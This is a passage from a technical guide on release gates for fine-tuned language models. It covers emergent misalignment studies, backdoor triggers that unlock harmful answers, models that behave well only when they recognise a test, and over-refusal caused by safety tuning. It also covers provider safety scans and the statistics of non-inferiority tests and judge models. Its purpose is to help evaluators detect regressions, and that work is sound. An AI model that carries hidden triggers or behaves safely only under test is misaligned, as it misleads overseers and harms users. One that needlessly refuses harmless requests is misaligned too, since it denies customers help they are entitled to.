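In all these experiments, fine-tuning changed how willing the models were to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless requests. This is called emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general.

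*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the training data was code with a security hole, and none mentioned the hole. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers first reported the finding in February 2025, and *Nature* published a fuller account in January 2026.

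Betley and colleagues trained other models to compare with those fine-tuned on insecure code. Training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the training data had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. They concluded that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content.

An ordinary safety test could miss the broad misalignment of models fine-tuned on insecure code, because these models typically still refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to accept such requests complied with them but did not become broadly misaligned. A release gate that contains only harmful requests would catch the models trained to comply but pass the insecure-code models, so it also needs ordinary questions that a misaligned model might answer badly.

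Eight questions are not many, however, and a single rate doesn't show what has gone wrong. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, EMERGE, with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and left out test items from the same subject area as the training data. For nearly every dataset, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls hardly changed.

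EMERGE measures each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

Δ = (r_tuned − r_base) / (1 − r_base)

Here r is the rate of the bad behaviour. The measure is 0 if the rate does not change and 1 if the fine-tuned model behaves badly every time. If the base model deceives in 60% of cases and the fine-tuned model in 77%, the measure is 0.17 / 0.40, or about 0.43. The same 17-point rise from a base rate of zero would give only 0.17, so a team should look at the raw rates as well.

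The average change across datasets and behaviours varied widely between models, from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Part of Ministral's change may come from lost ability, since the model also lost almost seven points on capability tests. Qwen's small change may be due more to the training method than to the model, because Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design and the LoRA adapters left a large part of it untouched.

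A model's average could be near zero even when one behaviour had changed seriously. Gemma-4-31B averaged 0.079, but its score for deception was 0.425. Domingues and colleagues also asked all 104 fine-tuned models the original eight questions. The answers tracked the overall size of the change fairly well, but among pairs of models with identical rates on these questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on the original questions but raised discrimination by 0.18 on the larger test.

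A team can choose test prompts more easily if it knows which ones are likely to draw harmful answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the base model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 chat prompts was from the training data. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful on prompts closer to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Changing only the format, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

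Mixing harmless data into harmful training data can hide the resulting misalignment from standard tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate rose to 22.3%. Training on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code did not reliably remove the misalignment.

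Another of their models was fine-tuned on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It behaved well on general questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the trip was a road trip.

A company's old support conversations could easily contain something similar, such as a few agents lying about refunds to get customers off the phone. Nobody has shown that this would cause emergent misalignment, but the company could check with little effort by asking the model its general safety questions twice, once on their own and once inside a support conversation with the product's usual instructions.

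### Measures to keep separate

"Safety" in a release gate can mean at least four different measurements:

| Measure | Test prompts | What to count | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Harmful requests | Answers that give real help | Lower |
| Refusal | Harmful requests | Answers that decline | Usually higher |
| Needless refusal | Safe requests that sound alarming | Answers that decline | Lower |
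| Harmful content | Harmful and ordinary requests | How harmful the text itself is | Lower |

Refusal and harmful compliance rates don't have to add up to 100%, because some replies are neither. If a caller asks how to get into her ex-husband's account, the assistant might explain how a court can order access to records, which neither refuses her request nor helps her break in. A useless reply of just "B" is also neither.

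Needless refusal has to be tested separately with harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. XSTest, a public test set, has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. A support team could add its own, such as "How do thieves usually get into accounts like mine?" from a worried customer. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports separate compliance rates for harmful requests, where lower is better, and harmless ones, where higher is better.

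This measure is especially important after a safety repair. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes training on 20,000 ordinary examples plus 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals, a common way to make a model safer. Early in training, a small Qwen model began to refuse harmless requests that looked toxic.

A gate that averages these measures can pass a model that has become much worse on one of them. In Han and Takahashi's audit, Qwen3-1.7B-FC was 18.5 points better than its base model at resisting harmful requests and 8.2 points better on cyberattacks, but its rate of needless refusal was 29.7 points worse. The average of the four scores fell by only 0.9 points, so a gate with a three-point margin would pass the model even though it would needlessly refuse customers far more often.

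Harmful content has to be measured separately from compliance because two answers can both count as compliance but differ greatly in the harm they do. One SORRY-Bench prompt asks for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner. In the experiment by Fraser and colleagues, the fine-tuned Llama model produced a rambling answer about the economy, and the Mistral model produced a list of crude insults. The evaluator marked both as compliance. A separate tool that scores toxicity from 0 to 1 gave the Llama answer 0.04 and the Mistral answer 0.90.

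### Coherence and test recognition

All four measures assume that the answer makes sense, so a coherence check has to come first. Otherwise the result depends on how the team treats incoherent answers. Suppose a base model gets 200 harmful prompts, refuses 180 and helps with 20. The fine-tuned model also helps with 20, but refuses only 80 and replies to the other 100 with a single letter. If the team counts the single-letter replies as safe, the rate of harmful compliance is 10% for both models. If the team drops them, the fine-tuned model's rate is 20%. If an evaluator marks them as unsafe, its rate is 60%.

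None of these figures is a fair comparison with the base model. Excluding incoherent answers, as EMERGE does, leaves fewer prompts, and these may be easier or harder than the full set. Domingues and colleagues warn that the remaining answers may be skewed. In their experiments, coherence fell in all eight models, by 26.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B. Counting every answer can make a model look harmless only because it can't write coherently. If the next training run fixes this, the model may start helping with requests it used to answer with nonsense such as "B".

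The simplest solution is to score coherence separately on the safety prompts and block the release if it falls by more than the margin. The team compares the safety scores only if the candidate passes. EMERGE uses judge models to rate coherence from 0 to 100 and counts anything above 50 as coherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how unlikely the text is according to another language model. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, but it can fail to flag a fluent answer to the wrong question. It also makes sense to count one-word replies and read a sample of the answers.

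If a product is supposed to give one-word answers, such as a model that sorts messages into categories, its owners can rewrite harmful requests in the format it uses. This may reveal new problems, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite research in which models stopped refusing harmful requests that were turned into multiple-choice questions.

Coherent answers can still mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. Published safety prompts have a recognisable style, often a single blunt request for something appalling, that real users seldom use. If a model has learned to behave well when a prompt looks like a test, its score measures its behaviour in tests, and nobody knows how far that behaviour carries over to conversations with customers.

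Recognising tests also affects the comparison between two models. If the fine-tuned model recognises tests more often than the base model, its harm rate may fall although it behaves no better with customers. If it recognises them less often, its harm rate may rise, and the gate will report a regression that happened only in the test. A bad score therefore still needs an explanation, even though a good one doesn't prove that the model is safe.

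An experiment by Qi and colleagues shows how much more harmful a model can be in real use than on a test. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt ended with three specific words. On the normal test its harmfulness rate was 4.2%, close to the original model's 1.8%. With the three words added, the rate was 63.3%. The researchers built this trigger on purpose. If a model instead behaved safely only when a prompt resembled a test, the cue would be vaguer, but the test result would look just as reassuring.

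A team can make a model less likely to recognise a test by writing prompts that look like its own customers' messages, with spelling mistakes and order numbers, and by putting the harmful request several turns into a normal conversation. If the model writes out its reasoning, the team can count how often each version mentions a test. This gives only a lower limit on how often the model recognises one, since it may react to a cue without mentioning it.

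### What hosted services check

Companies that fine-tune models for their customers usually run some safety checks. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two for the OpenAI models on its Azure service. Before training, the service scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds too much, the training job fails. After training, it simulates conversations with the finished model and looks for the same four kinds of harm. If the rate of harmful answers is too high, the customer can't deploy the model and receives a list of the categories the model failed. The customer can't change the thresholds, and the service records only whether the model is deployable.

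OpenAI's own check works in much the same way. It uses pass marks and 13 categories, including illicit advice, threats and sensitive data. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own tests to check that the model suits their purpose. The company is winding down the platform, but existing fine-tuned models will remain available until it retires their base models.

Providers' fine-tuning services may help keep models safe. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's platform, its harm score fell below the base model's, while the same datasets made the open-weight models more harmful. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during training or when the model answers.

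Scanning the training data can't solve the problem alone, because Alpaca contains nothing harmful for a scanner to find. In 2023, OpenAI's fine-tuning service even accepted all 100 openly harmful training examples from Qi and colleagues. They also ran the examples through OpenAI's general moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers.

The checks on finished models are narrower than a release gate. They use fixed pass marks instead of a comparison with the base model. Neither company describes a check for needless refusal, for coherence, or for misalignment that appears only in prompts resembling the training data. The checks also can't account for the risks of a particular product. An assistant that reads a customer's home address to a stranger might pass Microsoft's checks in all four categories, since the answer contains no violence, sexual content, hate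 or self-harm.

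## Testing whether one axis has got worse

A fine-tuned model should pass an axis only if the test results rule out a loss larger than the margin. The simpler rule of passing any model whose score hasn't fallen by a statistically significant amount lets bad models through when the test is small and blocks good ones when it is large. Both rules assume the scores are correct, which is a big assumption. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) raised one model's score on a mathematics test from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the filter that extracted the final answer from its output.

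### Why "no significant drop" is not enough

A significance test assumes that the two models are equally good and reports a drop only if the results would be surprising under that assumption. With few prompts, only a large drop would be surprising. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice and then gave it 35 harmful requests. The base model had refused 87.1% of the time, and the fine-tuned model refused 78.6%. This 8.5-point drop was within the noise, because a test of that size could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. A gate that blocked release only for a significant drop would therefore have passed the model.

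The rule also rewards a team for testing less. Suppose a fine-tuned model gets 6% of the prompts newly wrong and 4% newly right, whatever the size of the test set:

| Prompts | Measured change | Significant drop? | Largest loss the data allow | Within a 3-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 points | No | 7.2 points | Not shown |
| 1,000 | −2.0 points | Yes | 3.6 points | Not shown |
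| 10,000 | −2.0 points | Yes | 2.5 points | Yes |

The significance rule passes the model only on the smallest test, where the loss could exceed seven points. It blocks the model on the largest test, even though the team has good evidence there that the loss is acceptable.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that keeps part of its working memory at lower precision. Its accuracy fell by 0.79 points over about 25,000 questions, and the chance of a drop this large between equally good models was about 1 in 60,000. The loss is almost certainly real but small, since the same data rule out a loss of more than about 1.1 points. Their test suits changes that are supposed to cause no loss, such as a faster way of running the same model. Fine-tuning nearly always changes something, so it is more useful to measure how much.

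Singh collected 1,398 published comparisons between older models and their compressed versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only 4.9% of the comparisons showed that the two versions scored within two points of each other, and 26.5% showed a significant difference. In 69%, the test was too small to show either.

### The non-inferiority test

The alternative comes from clinical trials, where a new drug that is cheaper or easier to take may only have to be not much worse than the old one. Write D for the fine-tuned model's true accuracy minus the base model's, and m for the margin. The two hypotheses are:

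H₀: D ≤ −m (the loss is at least as large as the margin)

H₁: D > −m (any loss is smaller than the margin)

*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) compares a candidate with a reference model, starting from the assumption that the candidate is unacceptably worse. The candidate passes only if the data contradict that assumption. With a tiny test set, the candidate is therefore blocked, whereas the significance rule would release it.

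In practice the team calculates a lower confidence bound for the difference and checks it against the margin:

measured difference − z × SE > −m

SE is the standard error, which measures how much the difference typically varies from one test set to another. For a one-sided 95% bound, z is 1.645. A model whose true loss equals the margin then has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a worse model has a smaller chance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a stricter 2.5%, which raises z to 1.96. A team could reasonably use the stricter level for account security and the looser one for tone.

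An equivalence test also rules out a gain larger than the margin. Most axes, such as arithmetic, don't need this because improvement is welcome, but it suits answer length, where a large change in either direction may be unwelcome.

### The standard error comes from the disagreements

Suppose the team gives both models the same 1,000 prompts. The base model gets 84% right and the fine-tuned model 82%:

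| | Fine-tuned right | Fine-tuned wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Base right** | 780 | 60 |
| **Base wrong** | 40 | 120 |

The fine-tuned model lost b = 60 prompts and gained c = 40. Each prompt scores −1 if the fine-tuned model lost it, +1 if it gained it and 0 if the models agree. The average of these scores is the difference in accuracy, (c − b)/n, or −2.0 points.

The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Every lost or gained item has a square of 1, so the average square is (b + c)/n, and the variance is (b + c)/n − (b − c)²/n². Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference:

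SE = √[(b + c) − (b − c)²/n] / n

Here the standard error is √(100 − 0.4)/1,000, or 1.0 point. The lower bound is −2.0 − 1.645 × 1.0, or about −3.6 points, so the model fails a 3-point margin and passes a 5-point one. A team can report the 3.6 as well as the verdict, so that readers can apply their own margin. Kaplan does something similar with an "equivalence bound", the smallest range around zero that contains the whole confidence interval.

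A team that had only the two percentages would have to treat them as results from separate tests:

SE = √(0.84 × 0.16/1,000 + 0.82 × 0.18/1,000) ≈ 1.7 points

Without pairing, the bound would be −4.8, so a model that passes a 4-point margin with pairing would fail. Pairing only requires keeping the result for each prompt. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that it helps most when the two models do badly on the same questions, which is usually true of a model and its fine-tuned version. The gain varies a lot, though. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) applied the formula to models before and after fine-tuning, and found paired standard errors between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones.

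### How many prompts are enough

If the two models are really equally good, the standard error is roughly the square root of the disagreement rate divided by n. The disagreement rate is the share of prompts that only one model gets right, (b + c)/n. To pass reliably, the candidate needs a margin that is several standard errors wide, which leads to:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × disagreement rate / m²

The first z is 1.645, from the confidence bound. The second sets the power, the probability that a sound model passes, and is 0.842 for 80%. With 10% disagreement and a 2-point margin, n is 2.487² × 0.10/0.02², or about 1,550 prompts. Other combinations give:

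| Disagreement rate | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,090 | 770 | 340 |
| 10% | 6,180 | 1,550 | 690 |
| 20% | 12,370 | 3,090 | 1,370 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. The table assumes the fine-tuned model has lost nothing, so it understates the number needed if there is a small loss. If the model has lost one point, which a team with a 2-point margin has agreed to accept, it would pass a test of 1,550 prompts only about a third of the time. For it to pass 80% of the time, the test would need about 6,200 prompts, because the true loss is only one point below the margin.

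The formula is correct for a one-sided test, but Singh uses it for equivalence tests, which must also rule out a large gain. In that case it overstates the chance that two identical models would pass, which is about 60% rather than 80%.

The best estimate of the disagreement rate comes from earlier candidates on the same test. The difficulty of the questions is a poor guide to it. Among Singh's compressed models, the median rate was 14.0% on MMLU but 4.8% on GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. At a 2-point margin, MMLU therefore needs 2,164 questions and GPQA needs 749. Larger updates can cause more disagreement. Sheng and Lu's comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 implies a rate of about 18%, which would require almost 2,800 questions.

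A team with no earlier results can start from a rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). Across many tests and more than 100,000 pairs of models, the variance of the difference between their scores was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. For a base model with 84% accuracy, this suggests a disagreement rate of about 13%. A light fine-tune will probably disagree with its base model less often than two unrelated models disagree, so 13% should be a cautious estimate.

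Running the base model several times and dropping the questions that always come out the same way can also save money. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and 5,604 questions came out the same way every time. The remaining questions still captured 2,116 of the 2,472 changes caused by heavy compression. The margin has to change with the number of questions, because two points on the full set are about four points on half of it. The method is riskier for fine-tuning than for compression, because fine-tuning can destroy a skill that the base model showed every time. A gate should therefore keep at least a sample of the questions that the base model always gets right.

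It is better for the team to know before the test if it can't run enough prompts. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that comparisons of compressed and full-precision models are routinely too small, and recommends stating the smallest detectable effect in advance.

### When failures are rare

Suppose testers try 300 times to get the support assistant to read out another customer's address, and it never does. The measured failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the testers can't rule out a rate just below that.

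Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. For 300 trials, that limit is about 1%. One failure in 300 raises it to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. If callers make 50,000 such attempts a year, a failure rate of 1% means 500 addresses given to strangers. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure.

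If neither model ever fails, b and c are both zero, so the paired formula gives a standard error of zero and the fine-tuned model passes any margin, however small. A safer calculation uses only the lost items, because the loss in accuracy can't be larger than the share of items lost. If the fine-tuned model loses none of 300 items, the rule of three limits the loss to about one point. Even one point may be too much for a serious safety failure, and then the only solution is a bigger test.

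### Several answers to each prompt

Because a model's answers can vary between attempts, its score depends on two kinds of luck: which questions are in the test, and which answers the model happened to give. Miller separates them. If the model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is:

[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

x is the model's chance of getting a particular question right, so Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. E(σ²) is the average variance between answers to the same question. Having the model answer each question several times shrinks only the E(σ²) part. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. Further answers can never bring the reduction above two thirds, so the team needs new questions to go beyond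 that.

Wang found that when two models are compared, random variation in their answers usually matters more than which questions were chosen, because pairing has already removed much of the variation due to the questions. HumanEval, a coding test, has only 164 problems. For a typical pair of models that solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance. A paired comparison needs 8 points, and one that also averages several answers to each problem needs between 2 and 4. With some extra computing, a team with a small set of good prompts can therefore detect much smaller differences.

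With several answers per prompt, the difference d on each prompt can be a fraction, such as −0.4, so the calculation needs the general form of the paired standard error:

SE = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))]

The bar marks the average, and n is still the number of prompts. Two hundred prompts with five answers each count as 200 observations. Treating the answers as 1,000 separate observations could make the standard error less than half its proper size.

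Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to avoid randomness, because doing so changes the behaviour under test and can increase the part of the variance that repeated answers can't reduce. In one true/false example, that part triples.

### Prompts that belong together

The formulas so far also assume that the prompts are independent, but often they aren't. A reading test may have 15 questions about one passage, and a support team may write ten versions of the same refund complaint about a part-month bill. If the fine-tuned model can no longer handle part-month bills, it will probably fail all ten versions, and those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

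Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) √[Σ_c (Σ_{i in c} (dᵢ − d̄))²]

The outer sum runs over the groups and the inner one over the prompts in a group. The standard error grows if changes within a group go the same way, but changes little if gains and losses tend to cancel. Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models' scores on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was 1.34, three times the ordinary one of 0.44. On another reading test, it was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

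Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect directly by drawing many tests of 100 mathematics problems. When each problem came from a different template, the score typically varied by 2.7 points between tests. When the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% confidence interval was about as wide in both cases, so in the second case it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

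A rough correction multiplies the variance by the design effect:

1 + (v − 1)ρ

Here v is the number of prompts per group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the earlier example came from 100 templates with ten variants each, and ρ was 0.3. The design effect would be 3.7, so the test would be about as precise as one with 270 independent prompts. The standard error would rise from 1.0 to 1.9 points and the lower bound would fall to −5.2, so the model would fail the 5-point margin as well.

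The team should estimate ρ from the differences between the two models' scores. Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for the mathematics templates describes a single model's scores. If a template is hard for both models, pairing removes some of the similarity that ρ measures.

With very few groups, the clustered standard error is unreliable. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole groups, and with ten templates its 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two projects and never when they came from one. Qiu recommends estimating ρ from earlier results on other groups instead. For a support team, the simplest protection is to write more templates and fewer variants of each.

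### Mixed models

A mixed model handles repeated answers and grouped prompts in one calculation. In a typical version, the log-odds of a right answer are the sum of a term for the language model, a term for the question's difficulty and, if the questions are grouped, a term for the group. The mixed model treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that one model of this general kind reproduces Miller's paired and clustered formulas as special cases and extends to more than two language models.

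The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has promoted the approach in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the test) from generalised accuracy (performance on all questions like them). They tested 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. A release gate needs to measure generalised accuracy, because customers will ask questions that aren't in the test. The paired and clustered formulas above are already meant to estimate it.

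When their assumptions hold, mixed models give narrower intervals than simple averages and show where the variation comes from. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied from question to question. A team with results like these should add questions. On logical fallacies, more of the variation was between answers to the same question, in which case the team should collect more answers to each. Mixed models require extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of question difficulties, and someone who can check them. The team also has to convert the result from log-odds to percentage points before comparing it with a margin. For a gate with two models and independent prompts, the paired formula is enough.

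### Small test sets

The paired formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that this approximation works for thousands of prompts but usually makes error bars much too narrow for fewer than a few hundred. Many product tests are that small.

A popular alternative is the bootstrap, which resamples the test prompts at random, with repeats, thousands of times and measures how much the result varies. It doesn't assume a bell curve, but it can only reuse what is in the test. If a sample of 30 prompts contains no lost items, none of the resamples will contain one either.

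*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations of how often different 95% intervals contain the true difference between two models. The table shows the results for paired right-or-wrong scores. Bonett–Price is a small adjustment to the paired formula.

| Prompts | Bootstrap, simulated data | Bootstrap, real benchmarks | Bonett–Price, simulated data | Bonett–Price, real benchmarks |
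|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 63% | 83% | 99% | 98% |
| 30 | 76% | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| 50 | 83% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| 100 | 89% | 96% | 97% | 97% |

Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 prompts. On real benchmarks the bootstrap was roughly accurate from about 80 prompts, so the case against it looks weaker there. The simulated data deliberately included extreme cases, such as models that almost always pass or changes that nearly all go in one direction. Results on a safety axis often look like this, so the warning applies most strongly to safety, where a mistake would do most harm.

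To calculate the Bonett–Price interval, the team adds 1 to the number of lost items, 1 to the number of gained items and 2 to the number of prompts, then uses the paired formula as before. For 100 prompts with six lost and four gained, this moves the lower bound from −7.2 to −7.5 points. The adjustment also prevents a standard error of zero when no items change. With 30 prompts and no changes, the ordinary lower bound is 0 and the adjusted one is −7.3 points, so a gate with a 3-point margin would correctly block the model until the team had run more prompts.

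### Choosing the margin

In the 1,000-prompt example, whether the model ships depends on whether the margin is three points or five, and no formula gives the right margin. The most direct way to choose is to work out how a loss would affect users. If the assistant answers 20,000 billing questions a month, a 3-point margin allows up to 600 extra wrong answers a month. Someone who knows what happens after a wrong billing answer can judge whether better handling of late parcels is worth that. The margin should be smaller where each mistake does more damage. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* recommends the same for users who lose much more from a wrong action than from an unnecessary review.

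A team can also set the allowed loss by comparing it with something it already values. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) allows a compressed coding model to lose three points, about 16 of the 542 tasks, because that is less than the 5.2 or more points gained by moving from a model with three billion parameters to one with seven billion. The paper also checks other margins and finds the same verdicts from 2.6 to 3.1 points. This is a good check, but the range is narrow. Two models missed the 5% threshold with adjusted p-values of 0.051, so they could have passed with a slightly larger margin.

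Teams can also measure how much the base model's scores vary when the model hasn't changed. Kübler and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 8B with the same command, with different software and on different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the individual results changed, and the score on one task moved by 0.53 points. Kaplan compared repeated samples from the same model on 180 questions about self-interest, and the scores typically differed by about three points. A team that blocked any model whose score on Kaplan's test dropped by a point or more would often block a model that hadn't changed.

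It makes more sense to base the margin on the harm from a wrong bill than on this variation. The variation shrinks as the team adds prompts or answers, so a margin based on it would change even though the harm hadn't. The variation is better used to check whether the test is big enough. An easy way to do this is to run the base model against itself through the whole gate. If the base model fails, the test needs more prompts before the team can use it to judge any candidate.

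Sometimes a team can't run a test precise enough for the margin it wants. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports that its 2-point margin was fixed in advance but was also the smallest its paired comparisons could show. The team can accept a wider margin for a low-risk axis, as long as it records the reason. For a high-risk axis, it should treat the result as inconclusive and not ship the model.

A margin is arbitrary if nobody can explain why it was chosen over another number. Kübler and colleagues criticise earlier research for arbitrarily treating any drop of up to two points as negligible. The danger is greater when people choose the margin after seeing the results. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, a reviewer suggested a seven-point margin after the main results were known, and all five comparisons fell within it. *PRISM* labels the check exploratory and says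 that nobody had established seven points as negligible in practice.

Most published claims don't give a margin. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had set a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible". Even a margin written down beforehand can leave room for interpretation. Singh's plan set the margin at two points unless a claim stated its own, and for a while Singh treated each claim's largest reported difference as its stated margin. This raised the number of claims with too little data from one to five. Singh later withdrew that reading, and the count went back to one.

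## How judge models score answers and how their agreement with people is measured

A judge model reads a prompt containing an answer and writes a verdict on the answer. Researchers usually check judges by comparing their verdicts with people's. The best-known result is that a strong judge agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. That figure excludes ties. With ties included, the same judge agreed with people on only about two thirds of comparisons.

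### A judging call, step by step

Suppose the support assistant has replied to a customer whose parcel came a week late. Scoring the reply takes four steps:

1. A program builds the judge's prompt from the customer's message, the reply and a rubric, which describes what earns each grade. It may add a reference answer or a few graded examples.
2. The judge writes out its reasoning, if the instructions ask for any.
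3. The judge writes a verdict in a fixed format, such as a number from 0 to 4.
4. The program finds the verdict in the judge's text and records it, which is called parsing.

Small choices in the prompt can affect how well a judge model scores answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested judges on conversations with two questions. When they put the two turns in separate prompts, GPT-4 had trouble finding the assistant's earlier reply. It did much better when they put the whole conversation in one prompt and instructed it to focus on the second question.

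Parsing fails if the verdict is missing or in the wrong format, which happened in up to 3.8% of one judge's outputs in the same research. A judge can also reach its output limit while still reasoning. A release gate should count these failures separately for each model, because dropping them could remove more of one model's bad answers than the other's.

The program can also record the probability the judge gave each possible score. A judge that writes "3" may have given 3 a probability of 60% and 4 a probability of 40%, for an average of 3.4. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that this average consistently worked better than the most likely score. Many providers don't reveal the probabilities, but a team can approximate the average by running the judge several times with some randomness and averaging the scores.

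### One answer or two

With pointwise scoring, the team can check the grades against a fixed minimum and reuse the base model's grades for the next candidate, as long as the judge stays the same. Zheng and colleagues warn that grades are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes. Grades can also miss small differences, since two answers can both earn a 3 even when one is slightly better.

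Pairwise scoring is more sensitive to such differences. On the first questions in the conversations, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched people's 66% of the time, and its pointwise grades did so 60% of the time. However, the order of the answers can affect a pairwise verdict, so evaluators usually ask twice, with the order reversed the second time, and record a win only if the same answer wins both times.

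A pairwise verdict also doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable. If both versions of the assistant promise a refund the company won't pay, the judge may prefer the more polite answer. The verdicts can be scored −1 for a loss, 0 for a tie and +1 for a win and used in the paired formula for a non-inferiority test, but the margin then has a different meaning. A 3-point margin allows the fine-tuned model to lose three more comparisons per hundred than it wins, whether the losing answers are slightly clumsy or seriously wrong.

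### References, rubrics and scales

In reference-based scoring, the judge compares answers with a correct one. Zheng and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. The number fell to 6 when they told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when they had it solve the problem separately and included its solution in the judging prompt. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems by itself, but seeing the wrong answers misled it.

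A reference answer works well when there is one correct answer, such as the amount of a part-month bill. If the task is to write an apology, a judge model given a sample as its reference may mark down a different apology that is just as good. Reference-free scoring avoids this problem, but the judge must be able to distinguish good answers from bad ones without an example.

A rubric can have one grade for the whole answer or separate yes/no items. *BLUEX v2* (2026) used itemised rubrics for Brazilian university entrance exams. Two people agreed with each other on 94.5% of the items, and the judge agreed with one on 89.5% and the other on 87.0%. The judge's most common mistake was giving credit where the people didn't. For invented acronyms, one of the kinds of work scored in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the rank correlation between people's scores and a judge's was only 0.156.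 The two papers' tasks are too different to prove that itemised rubrics are better, but separate items do show where the judge and the people disagree. The fictional Good Vibes Corp, whose rubric covered only tone, could add an item on whether the reply promises anything the company can't confirm.

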